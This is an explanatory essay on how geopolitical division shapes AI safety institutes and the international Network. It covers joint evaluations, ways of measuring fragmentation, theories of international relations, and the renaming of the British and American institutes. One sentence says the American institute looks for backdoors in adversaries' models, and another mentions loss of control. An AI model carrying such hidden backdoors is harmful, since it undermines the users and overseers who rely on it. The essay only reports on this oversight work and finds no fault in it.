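# How geopolitical fragmentation affects the capacity of international AI safety institutions

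## The institutions, their capacity, and the division between states

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Governments began setting up these institutes in 2023, and the British and American ones are the best known. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026), CAISI is the federal entity responsible for evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union have counterparts. Some are separate institutes, and others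 are offices with broader duties, such as the European Commission's AI Office.

Companies in the United States and China make most frontier models, but people use them worldwide. An AI safety institute therefore needs other institutes' results and methods, speakers of the languages it wants to test in, and sometimes the model itself, all from abroad. Whether it gets them depends partly on relations between governments. Geopolitical fragmentation, the division of states into rival groups that trade, share technology and cooperate less with each other, can change what these institutes and related international bodies are able to do.

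### An evaluation from start to finish

An institute's core work is evaluation, which means running a model through a set of tasks under controlled conditions and judging what it does. A joint exercise of July 2025 is a useful example because the participants published their methods and how they divided the work. They tested AI agents, which are models that act through tools, for example by running code or sending messages, instead of only answering questions.

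*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) points out that developers decide who may use their models and in what form, so an institute that wants to examine an unreleased model must first reach an agreement with the company. The evaluators then decide what to look for. Nine institutes divided the agent exercise into two strands, with Singapore's institute leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and AISI leading the work on cybersecurity. Their report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), explains that agent testing was so new that the institutes were less interested in scores than in learning where the methods go wrong.

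The next step is writing the tasks. Kenya's institute built new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and was one of only two members outside the leads to contribute new ones. It also translated test material into Kiswahili, one of the nine languages in the fraud and leakage strand.

Running the models is the step that requires computing power and working access, and the participants' roles in it differed. Singapore and Britain ran the principal tests, Australia ran independent tests, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests or variations. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model; the lead institute ran the Kenyan tasks.

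For the fraud and leakage strand, the institutes tested two models as agents and used two others to judge the agents' behaviour. Human annotators then reviewed the results and could consult the judging models' verdicts. This saves labour, but an annotator who can see a verdict may be swayed by it, so agreement between human and machine is weaker evidence than it looks. The judging models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The scores were then analysed using the lead institutes' framework, and the published report included Kenyan staff among its co-authors.

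### The Network

The institutes ran this exercise as members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The Network dates from November 2024 and was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members confirmed the current name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

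The Network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. A second exercise, in February 2025, had a multilingual part and a cybersecurity part. The United States did not take part in the third, the agent exercise, and its role in the second is less clear. Adan and colleagues count it as a participant in the second exercise as a whole, but the report on the multilingual part, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), lists representatives of only the other nine members. Writing in November 2026, Adan and colleagues found no published joint test later than July 2025.

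Since then the Network's visible output has been guidance on method. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the points of agreement that the Network's members set out in February 2026. They agreed that evaluators should fix their objective before designing a test, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and give uncertainty estimates with their results. Evaluators should also decide whether to measure a model's behaviour under everyday conditions or the most harm it could do. Measuring the latter requires elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, because a model that fails with a careless prompt may succeed with a better one. The members left open how much evaluators should publish when a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

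The first full best-practice document followed at a meeting in Seoul later in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document, which covers the choice of objectives and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), comparability between evaluations, elicitation, and practical matters such as logs and debugging. It is written for third-party evaluators, meaning testers outside the company that built the model. Individual members published on the open questions at the same time. Canada's institute argued for maximum transparency about aims and methods, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack. The French institute advised evaluators short of time and computing power to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it.

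The Network has no legal powers. It cannot order a company to hand over a model, and nobody is obliged to follow its guidance. Any powers its members have come from their own governments or, for the AI Office, from EU law. China, one of the two main producers of frontier models, is not a member. The Network can still study how models behave in Mandarin, as Singapore did in the multilingual exercise, but it has no counterpart in China with which to compare results. The agent exercise similarly covered Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute.

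Governments have met at AI summits since 2023, including one in India in February 2026. Britain funds an international scientific report on the state of AI safety. The UN has a Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 researchers released their first assessment in July 2026, and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss such evidence. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, introduces both in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) began in Shanghai in July 2026.

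### What capacity consists of

Capacity means what an institution can do. It has five parts, and each leaves some trace that an outsider can check.

| Part | What it covers | An observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | What governments tell the body to do and allow it to do | The tasks and powers in its founding text |
| Access | Whether it can reach the models it wants to study, and how deeply | The number of models it tested before release |
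| Information | What it learns from companies, governments and other institutes, and what it may pass on | Test results or incident reports that crossed a border |
| Resources | Money, computing power and skilled people | Whether it can run and repeat a test by itself |
| Uptake | Whether governments and companies act on its findings | A release that a company changed or delayed after a finding |

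These signs are rough. A count of pre-deployment tests (tests by an outside body before a model's release) doesn't show how long the institute spent on each test or how much access it had. Access ranges from typing in questions and reading the answers to inspecting the model's internal workings, which some safety questions require. Two institutes with the same count may therefore have learned very different amounts. Uptake is the hardest to observe, since a company that changes a model after a test may have planned to do so anyway.

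Strength in one part of an institute's capacity does not make up for weakness in another. Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of dedicated computing power. Between the second and third joint tests, Kenya moved from annotating answers to designing tasks, but there is no record of it moving towards running models. National income does not fully explain this, because Canada, a rich country, also has no documented run in any of the three exercises. The records do not show whether the two countries chose that role or had to accept it.

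Adan and colleagues interpret the pattern as a gap in control as much as in capacity. Their framework separates design authority, the power to decide what evaluators test and how, from infrastructure authority, control over the computers, data, funds and model access that a test needs. They coded 29 records covering ten institutes across the three exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. They argue that more resources on the same terms would leave participants dependent on the lead institutes.

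Part of that argument is true by definition, as they acknowledge in their parallel study of twelve African projects. They count the ability to run and repeat tests as a component of independence, so an institute that lacks it cannot score high. Even so, an institute that tests on another country's platform keeps its capacity only while that country is willing to share, and membership of a network can hide this dependence while relations are good.

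### Division is not the same as overlap

The number of international bodies working on AI risk is a poor measure of how divided states are. Institutional overlap, where several international bodies work on the same question and none has authority over the others, can arise even among friendly states. Finlay names three efforts that have proceeded largely in isolation: the UK-funded report on AI safety, the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, and a forthcoming report from the Global South. Britain and Singapore belong to the same Network and led the agent exercise together, so rivalry between them is unlikely to explain why the first two efforts ran separately.

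Fragmentation can also occur where institutions do not overlap. The UN General Assembly is a single body that includes every member state, and researchers use its roll-call votes to measure how far apart states have moved.

Finlay hopes the UN Dialogue will produce a roadmap connecting the separate scientific efforts. That may well be enough to address duplicated work, but it would help much less when a government withholds a model or test result because it fears what a rival would do with it.

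### Measuring division by votes

In 2017 the political scientists Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten published a widely used method for turning votes in the General Assembly into distances between states. *Measuring Geopolitical Fragmentation* (Airaudo, De Soyres and colleagues, 2025) explains the steps. The model gives each country a position on a single line, called its ideal point. Each vote has two thresholds on that line. Countries beyond one tend to vote yes, countries beyond the other tend to vote no, and those in between tend to abstain. Each vote also has a discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply it separates countries, so a nearly unanimous vote has almost no influence on the result. The model then estimates the positions that best fit each year's votes. The distance between countries *i* and *j* is the absolute difference between their ideal points, |θᵢ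 − θⱼ|.

Airaudo and colleagues, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, turn these distances into a score for how each country stands between the two largest powers:

score = (distance to China − distance to US) / (distance to China + distance to US)

The score runs from −1, full alignment with China, to +1, full alignment with the United States. If China is at 0 on a line, a third country at 3 and the United States at 4, the third country's score is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1), or +0.5. If the United States then moves to 6 and the others stay in place, the score falls to (3 − 3) / (3 + 3), or 0, and the third country looks neutral even though its votes haven't changed.

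Airaudo and colleagues found that countries moved towards the United States between 2021 and 2023, rich democracies most of all. The trend then reversed. *The Shape of the Fractured World in 2026*, which uses Capital Economics' own dashboard, shows voting alignment between the United States and its allies falling from a record high under President Biden to a record low in 2025. Some commentators took the falling agreement rates as proof that the world was drifting towards China.

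*The world isn't moving away from the U.S* (2026), written for Good Authority by the scholar who maintains the ideal-point database, disputes that other countries are moving away from the United States. The rate at which two countries vote together doesn't show which of them moved. But the UN General Assembly votes on many of the same resolutions every year, and a country that changes its vote on an identical text has clearly moved. The United States changed its vote in this way 12 times in 2025, more than in any earlier year, compared with four times in 2018 and three in 2019. On these repeated resolutions, 104 countries, including the main American allies, changed no votes, and most of the others changed one or two. The American record was so unusual that the ideal-point model pushed the country towards the far end of the scale, so the direction of the move is probably more reliable than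 its exact size.

A growing distance between the United States and its allies matters more for the Network than the distance between Washington and Beijing, because it divides the Network's own members, and China is not one of them. It need not stop cooperation. Capital Economics sees no sign that the core American alliances are breaking apart, and finds most of the movement among countries outside that core, with India going from a pro-American position to an unaligned one and Saudi Arabia moving away from China.

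UN General Assembly votes give an incomplete picture of how states are divided. *Two Ways Trump May Attack the UN* (Coggins, Hong and Morse, 2025) notes that the Assembly holds roll-call votes on only about 90 resolutions a year and passes many more by consensus. States can also miss votes on purpose. On a 2025 resolution on Ukraine that the United States opposed, 65 states abstained and another 16 were absent, but press reports mostly overlooked the absences. Results also depend on which votes are counted. When Airaudo and colleagues used only economic resolutions, some countries looked more neutral than they did on the full record.

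Ideal points are a particularly weak measure of division over AI. According to Finlay, all 193 members supported the resolution that created the UN's scientific panel, and a unanimous vote does not affect ideal points. The measure reflects disputes over nuclear arms, human rights and Gaza, and barely reflects AI. A large distance between two countries' ideal points is a reason to expect trouble between their institutes, but it is not evidence that the trouble has occurred.

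### Measuring division by a composite index

Votes are one symptom among several. Fernández-Villaverde, Mineyama and Song (2024), in *Are We Fragmented Yet?*, combine 16 of them, in four groups. Trade includes openness, tariffs and the number of restrictions; finance includes foreign investment and capital controls; mobility includes migration and patent flows; politics includes wars, sanctions and UN votes. A simple average would weight all 16 equally for no good reason. The economists instead treat fragmentation as something nobody can observe directly, of which each indicator gives a noisy reading:

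indicator = own trend + sensitivity × group factor + noise

group factor = common factor + a part specific to the group

The data determine the sensitivities, which may change over time. The common factor is the index. Because all the series are standardised, the index's level has no natural unit, and only its rises and falls are meaningful.

The index was stable from 1975 to the early 1990s, then fell from the mid-1990s as the Soviet bloc dissolved and China joined the World Trade Organization. It began rising with the financial crisis of 2007–2008, rose faster between 2017 and 2020, paused, and from 2022 rose to its highest level in the series. Trade fragmentation hardly accelerated after 2008 and rose only in the later years, while political fragmentation rose sharply, well above the common factor.

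The economists began by assuming that changes specific to one group would be small compared with changes common to all, so the broad agreement among the groups partly reflects that assumption. The political group diverged despite it, which makes that result more convincing than the agreement. The common factor kept much the same shape when the economists regrouped the indicators and tried simpler methods.

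One weakness of the index as a guide to the present is its age. The series stops in the first quarter of 2024, and several components stop much earlier: tariffs in 2014, UN votes in 2015, and patent flows in 2019. It therefore misses the period in which, according to the World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026), tariffs and investment restrictions spread beyond geopolitical rivals to traditionally aligned economies. This finding about trade and finance is consistent with the change in American voting.

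The other weakness is that none of the 16 indicators specifically tracks export controls on chips, access to AI models or the exchange of safety research. The closest measure of shared knowledge is patent flows. Economic division also varies by technology. Airaudo and colleagues found that trade between politically distant countries suffered less in high-technology goods than in simpler goods, possibly because a few places dominate production and buyers cannot easily switch. But government interventions aimed at strategic sectors, including advanced technology, were especially common between distant states.

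## What theories of international relations predict

UN votes and fragmentation indexes show how far apart states have moved, but not how that distance would affect an AI safety institute. International relations, the branch of political science that studies dealings between states, has several theories about when states cooperate despite rivalry. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers had mostly described the new international arrangements for AI and done little to explain them. It groups the possible explanations under power, interests and ideas. Most of the theories are decades older than AI safety institutes, and applying any of them to the institutes takes some inference. A prediction is useful only if some possible event would count against it.

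### Relative gains

Realism starts from anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their promises. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that anarchy makes states care about relative gains, meaning what a state gains from cooperation compared with what its rival gains. A partner may later become an enemy, so a state may turn down an agreement that would benefit it if the partner would benefit more. Grieco put this in a formula:

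U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's gain, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between them. U is the agreement's value to the state after accounting for that gap. If k were zero, the state would care only about its own gain.

Suppose two states could run a shared safety test worth 4 to one and 6 to the other. For the state that gains 4, U = 4 − k(6 − 4), or 4 − 2k. If k is 1, the test is worth 2 to it. If k is 2, it is indifferent, and above 2 it refuses. The other state gets 6 + 2k and accepts at any k. In general, the state with the smaller gain refuses once k exceeds V / (W − V), so a narrower gap makes refusal less likely. If the state with the larger gain could transfer 1 unit to the other, for example by paying more of the costs, both would gain 5 and k would no longer affect either state's decision.

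Grieco held that k, a state's sensitivity to gaps between its own gains and its partner's, is above zero even between allies. It is lower between old allies with a common enemy, and higher when a state is losing ground or when its partner could turn the gains into military strength. The theory therefore predicts trouble mainly in two parts of an institute's capacity, information and access. A method for drawing out a model's hacking ability helps an institute measure the danger, but it also helps an attacker, so a state would be least willing to share it with its main rival. Guidance on how to report uncertainty has little military use, so states would probably keep sharing it.

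The theory would be hard to defend if a state regularly gave a military rival knowledge that was worth more to the rival than to itself, with no compensation or common threat to explain it. Nobody can observe k directly, so a realist can always explain a refusal to share by saying afterwards that k must have been high. A fair test would rank pairs of states by k in advance, for instance by assuming that it is higher between the United States and China than between the United States and Britain, and then check whether states share less where k is assumed to be higher.

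Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found faults in Grieco's account even on realist assumptions. Grieco wrote that a state refuses or limits cooperation whenever it expects its partner to gain more, but his formula sometimes implies otherwise. If the state gains 25, its partner gains 60, and the state's sensitivity to the gap (k) is 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. Because this is positive, the state cooperates despite the large gap.

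Lieshout's other objection, which is more important for AI safety, is that Grieco left out what happens if there is no agreement. A state may resent how much an ally will gain and still join the alliance, because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. In the example of the shared test, refusing was worth zero. If both states expected to lose 3 from an accident that the test would have prevented, refusing would be worth −3, and the first state would accept unless k exceeded 3.5. Two rivals that both expect a serious accident can therefore cooperate despite suspicion that would otherwise prevent cooperation. They must agree that the danger is real, which is one reason to expect scientific assessments of AI risk to matter.

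### When the gap matters less

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) accepts that relative gains can block cooperation between two states, but shows that the effect weakens as the number of states grows. A calculation much simpler than Snidal's model illustrates this. Suppose a state compares its gain with the average gain of nine others and runs the shared test with only one of them. The state gains 4, its partner gains 6, and the other eight gain nothing, so the average among the nine is about 0.67. The state falls behind its partner but ends up well ahead of the average. If it refuses, the partner may run the test with someone else, and the state then falls behind both.

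This calculation is encouraging for the ten-member Network, but much less so for an arrangement between Washington and Beijing alone. It also assumes that each state cares equally about all the others. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states matter most, as the United States and China do in frontier AI. If American officials compare their country only with China, the two-state case applies however many governments take part.

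Snidal also found that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation much less when the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Choosing a common format for test results is more like choosing which side of the road to drive on, since nobody gains by departing from it. A mutual promise to hold back dangerous models is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, so the same two governments might cooperate on a test format but not on holding back models.

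Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, derived the concern about gaps from the constraints states face, whereas Grieco built it into what they want. The states in Powell's model want only to do well for themselves. If one of them can turn an advantage into military force, and war would do it little enough harm to be tempting, the other has reason to worry about the gap. If war would do too much harm, the same gap hardly matters and cooperation becomes possible. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a political scientist who teaches this debate, draws out the implication that a state's concern with relative gains should be explained by its security situation, and that scholars who simply assume how strong that concern is will talk past each other.

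For AI safety institutes, this makes the content of a finding as important as the relations between their governments. A finding that a model flatters its users is useless to a foreign army, but a working method for attacking power grids might not be. Tallberg and colleagues similarly suggest that the zero-sum logic of military AI may apply less to civilian uses. However, the boundary between military and civilian uses depends on what governments believe. A government that expects AI to decide future wars will treat more safety research as a military secret. Powell's version would look wrong if rivals withheld harmless findings as firmly as dangerous ones.

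Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated these results in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out reasons other than war to fear a partner's gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result about the number of states does not depend on the disputed assumptions. Grieco's objection to Powell has some merit in the case of AI, because a government might fear that a partner with better testing will later dictate technical standards to it, even if war between them is unthinkable.

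### Institutionalism

Institutionalists accept that states are self-interested and live under anarchy, but they expect more cooperation than realists do. They often start from a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* gives a version in which two players each lose 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 10. Defecting is the better choice in a single round, but over three rounds each player loses 3 if both always cooperate and 15 if both always defect. Even so, players who know which round is the last have reason to defect in it, and therefore in the earlier rounds too. To sustain cooperation, they need a game with no known last round and some way of noticing when the other side cheats.

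International institutions can help governments find out whether others are keeping their agreements. In *The demand for international regimes* (1982), Keohane argued that governments want regimes (agreed rules and procedures on a subject) because they supply information and reduce transaction costs, the expense of negotiating agreements and checking that others keep them. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he borrowed a point from the economics of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer a low price, so owners of good cars keep them off the market. Similarly, a government that can't judge the safety tests a foreign model has passed will discount the result, which gives the other side less reason to test carefully. A common method of evaluation makes the result easier to believe.

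In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane added that a regime that supplies good information creates demand for its own continuation, even if the balance of power that produced it changes. Officials who already work together can continue with little effort, while a new body would require new negotiations. On this theory, the Network should survive worsening relations among its members as long as they learn things from it that would be harder to learn alone.

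Institutionalist theory would be weakened if an unrelated quarrel led governments to abandon a useful source of information that takes little to maintain. It would also be weakened if a body kept its name and meetings but its members stopped sharing information, because surviving on paper takes very little effort. So far the Network's record is mixed. Its members agreed on new guidance in 2026, as institutionalists would expect, but Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after July 2025.

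Institutionalists have had some success with predictions of this kind. John Mearsheimer, a prominent realist, forecast in 1990 that NATO would decline without the Soviet threat. Keohane and Martin (1995) cited the forecast against him five years later, when the alliance was still in place. They claimed only that institutions sometimes matter and that scholars should find out under what conditions. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* agrees that institutions supply information and make commitments more credible, but objects that realists could accept this too, and that neither side explains well when it will be enough.

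### Leadership

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country was stabilising the world economy. Doing so required a country to keep its market open to others' unsold goods, continue lending abroad, and provide cash in a panic. Britain was no longer able to do this, and the United States was unwilling. Political scientists generalised this argument into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that strong international regimes depend on one dominant state and weaken as power disperses.

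The reasoning rests on public goods, which everyone can use whether or not they helped to pay. Suppose a shared set of safety tests costs 10 to maintain and is worth 12 to the largest state and 3 to each of nine others. The largest state will pay for the tests alone, because 12 is more than 10. If it leaves, the tests are still worth 27 in total to the remaining nine, but none of them will spend 10 to get 3. The tests will deteriorate unless several states agree to share the cost.

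That last condition is the theory's weak point. In the example, four states could cover the cost by paying 2.5 each, and each would still come out ahead. Snidal argued more generally in an earlier article, *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), that a small group can take over from a leader if its members can organise themselves. Keohane's argument strengthens this objection, since an existing regime makes it easier for the group to organise. Scholars have found little evidence for the stronger claim that cooperation needs a single dominant state.

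The theory's predictions for AI mostly concern resources. A published testing method is a public good, but early access to a model is not, because a company can grant it to one institute and refuse another. If the largest contributor to the Network withdrew, joint tests and shared tools should decline first. If the remaining members kept up the same work with their own money, that would support Snidal's argument. The leader's money will be difficult to separate from its other contributions. The United States has government testers, large computing resources and most of the leading Western developers, and a group of smaller states could replace the testers and computing resources more easily than the developers.

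### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that connections in economic networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs. Banks around the world, for example, send most of their international payment instructions through one messaging system, SWIFT. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

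The United States has used SWIFT both to gather information and to cut off access. After the attacks of September 2001, it searched SWIFT's records for terrorist finance. In 2018 SWIFT, a Belgian company, suspended Iranian banks under American pressure, although European governments wanted to keep trade with Iran alive. Relative gains should matter less between allies, but the Iranian case shows that a state can use a chokepoint against anyone who depends on it, including its allies.

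Frontier AI has a similar structure, because a few companies make the leading models and governments have legal power over the companies on their territory. The theory predicts that the government at the hub will share only part of what it learns about the models, and that it will use access to bargain with allies as well as rivals. The 2026 limits on model access are the most direct test of these predictions so far.

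In Farrell and Newman's theory, a government that controls a chokepoint also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it use that control, and its leverage shrinks when others can find a substitute. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a partial substitute because an institute can study them without permission from the maker or its government. Coercion also gives other states a reason to build alternatives, so over a longer period the theory predicts more spending on national institutes and computing power outside the hub, some of which could increase the world's total testing capacity.

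If allies kept steady access through a serious dispute, even though the government at the hub could legally cut them off, that would count against the theory. A restriction aimed only at an adversary would not distinguish the theory from relative gains, since both predict it.

### Epistemic communities

The theories so far assume that governments already know what they want. In an influential 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas pointed out that on technical questions they often don't, and that they turn to experts for help. He called a network of such experts an epistemic community if its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. These communities have the most influence when decision-makers are uncertain, and they keep it longest when their members hold government posts.

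AI evaluation meets some of these conditions. Decision-makers are uncertain about what models can do, and the institutes put technical experts inside government. In February 2026 the Network's members agreed on points of method, which are shared standards for judging evidence. Haas's theory predicts that such standards will keep spreading through staff contacts and publications even as diplomatic relations worsen. It also predicts that countries will adopt them more readily where evaluators have direct access to ministers.

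A shared method is weaker than a full epistemic community, though. Two evaluators may agree on how to measure a model's ability to assist a cyberattack but disagree on whether their governments should restrict the model. They are also civil servants, and a ministry can forbid them to talk to foreign colleagues. The theory would fail if experts began to interpret the same evidence according to their governments' positions. If the experts still agreed but their governments ignored them, that would show that shared knowledge is not enough to sustain cooperation.

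In the preprint *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) expects technical cooperation on AI to coexist with strategic rivalry without softening it. The argument relies on a 2020 study of the EU and Russia by the political scientist Tom Casier, who found that trade, energy and educational exchanges continued while security relations broke down. On this account, people who solve concrete problems together continue to see each other in concrete terms, but leaders who think about an abstract adversary do not adopt that view from them. Conflict spreads to technical work mainly when leaders choose to extend it, for example through sanctions.

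That case became less reassuring after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the gas trade between Russia and the EU shrank to a fraction of its former size, largely because of political decisions. This fits Casier's account of how conflict spreads, but it means that technical cooperation lasts only as long as leaders are willing to leave it alone.

### Contested multilateralism

States that are dissatisfied with an international body can move an issue to an existing body that suits them better, or they can found a new one. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), call the first regime shifting and the second competitive regime creation. Their example of the second is the International Renewable Energy Agency, which Germany and other supporters of renewable energy founded in 2009 because they thought the International Energy Agency favoured fossil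 and nuclear fuels.

The result is often a regime complex, a set of overlapping international bodies and rules on one subject with no hierarchy among them. Tallberg and colleagues described AI governance this way in 2023 and noted that research on other subjects associates regime complexes with inconsistent rules and with forum shopping, where a state chooses the body most likely to give the result it wants. For AI safety institutes, this would mean that a government or company unhappy with one body's findings could look for another with more convenient ones.

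Morse and Keohane's theory is about states that are dissatisfied with an existing institution and use another one to challenge its rules or mission, so overlap alone does not confirm it. WAICO would fit the theory if its founders wanted it to displace rules or methods that other bodies promote, but not if its members mainly wanted help with AI that no existing body offered. The theory would look wrong for AI if dissatisfied states mostly stayed in existing bodies and tried to reform them, even when they had alternatives.

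A rival body can also increase capacity. It may serve states that had no access to testing before, or push an older body to admit new members and take their concerns more seriously. Two bodies that test the same models by different methods could catch each other's errors, but only if each publishes enough for the other to check. They are less likely to publish that much as their rivalry intensifies.

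### Telling the predictions apart

Several of these theories can explain the same event, such as the American absence from the Network's agent exercise of July 2025. A leadership theorist would see a large contributor pulling back, and a follower of Farrell and Newman might see a state that doesn't need to share. Concern about relative gains explains the absence less well, because China is not a member, unless American officials feared that results would leak. The American institute may also have been short of staff. One missed exercise is not enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

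Patterns over time are more informative. If sharing falls only with military rivals and only on dangerous subjects, that supports Powell's version of relative gains. If allies lose access during an unrelated trade dispute, that supports the chokepoint theory. If joint testing shrinks for lack of money while members still exchange sensitive findings, leadership is the better explanation.

All these theories were written mainly about states, which is a weakness when applying them to AI because companies decide who may test an unreleased model unless a government compels them. A company might restrict access to protect trade secrets, and outsiders could mistake this for a government using a chokepoint. Tallberg and colleagues recommend adding theories of how companies and other non-state actors influence international rules. Domestic politics is another gap, since a new government can rewrite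 an institute's mandate even if the country's foreign relations stay the same.

None of the founding texts discusses AI safety institutes, so the table applies each theory to the five parts of capacity.

| Theory | Mandate | Access | Information | Resources | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gains | Moves towards national security | Closes to the main rival first, and stays wider for allies | Findings with military uses stop crossing borders; harmless methods continue | More national spending, less pooling with rivals | Governments distrust findings from rivals |
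| Institutionalism | Changes slowly | Continues where it helps governments check claims | The most durable part | Modest contributions continue | Higher where common methods make results credible |
| Leadership | Shrinks if the largest payer leaves | No clear prediction | Fewer joint tests and shared tools | Fall first, unless a small group takes over | Weaker without a leading state to press for action |
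| Weaponised interdependence | The hub state's institute serves its foreign policy | The hub state restricts it, for allies too | The hub state learns more than it shares | Other states pay for substitutes | Companies respond first to the hub state |
| Epistemic communities | Experts shape the technical tasks | No clear prediction | Methods keep spreading despite poor relations | No clear prediction | Higher where experts hold government posts |
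| Contested multilateralism | Rival bodies adopt competing missions | Each body mainly reaches models from its own side | Flows within groups more than between them | Duplication, though total spending may rise | States choose the findings that suit them |

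## Changes of mandate: from safety to security and measurement

Relative-gains theory predicts that rivalry will move the mandates of AI safety institutes towards national security. Between February 2025 and May 2026, four of the bodies involved dropped the word "safety" from their names. The names alone are weak evidence for the prediction, because an institute can do the same work under a new name, or change its work while keeping its name and official tasks.

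### Britain, February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced the first change at the Munich Security Conference, renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says AISI should concentrate on the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It adds that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* describes safety as a slightly wider remit that also includes misinformation from chatbots and AI's effects on society.

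The main addition was a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that he had also told AISI to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. He stressed that danger might come from the models themselves as well as people who misuse them, so loss of control stayed on the agenda.

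Kyle said that AISI's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both had an interest in playing down the change, but the announcement names no project that AISI would stop. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute*, AISI's present mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. That mission is broad enough to cover nearly everything AISI did before.

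### The United States, June 2025

The American institute's tasks changed more. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) says the old institute's job was to understand and define the risks of AI and offer guidance on reducing them. According to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, the job included creating measures that businesses could use to test systems before launch.

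The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives CAISI a new list of tasks. CAISI still writes guidelines, makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models, but its evaluations now concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The department's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. None of the listed tasks covers bias or effects on society, although the list doesn't explicitly exclude them.

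Several additions to CAISI's mandate reflect rivalry. CAISI assesses the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. It looks for backdoors (hidden ways of controlling a system) and foreign influence in adversaries' models. It also represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and works with other parts of NIST to secure American dominance of international AI standards.

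Opposing foreign regulation affects allies as much as adversaries, because the European Union has the most comprehensive AI law and belongs to the Network alongside the United States. This fits the prediction, drawn from Farrell and Newman, that when a state controls a chokepoint, its institute will serve its foreign policy.

Geopolitical rivalry explains what Washington added to the institute's mandate better than what it removed. Capacity Media links the overhaul to a domestic dispute over "woke AI" and cites a Wired report that the institute's staff were told to prioritise reducing ideological bias in the systems they evaluated. Carvao (2025) sees the new mandate as shifting emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and finds Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because he said both that CAISI would hold developers to national security standards and that such standards would no longer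 limit them.

### The Network and the American consortium

By the time the Network's members met in December 2025, neither the British nor the American institute had "safety" in its name, and the Network dropped the word too. The UK government attributed the change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. Its announcement lists no work that the members would stop, and it presents evaluation as a way to build public trust and so encourage people to adopt AI. The agent exercise had already focused more on methods than on scores, so the new name mostly describes what the members were already doing. The renaming is unlikely to have caused the gap in published joint tests, which began five months earlier.

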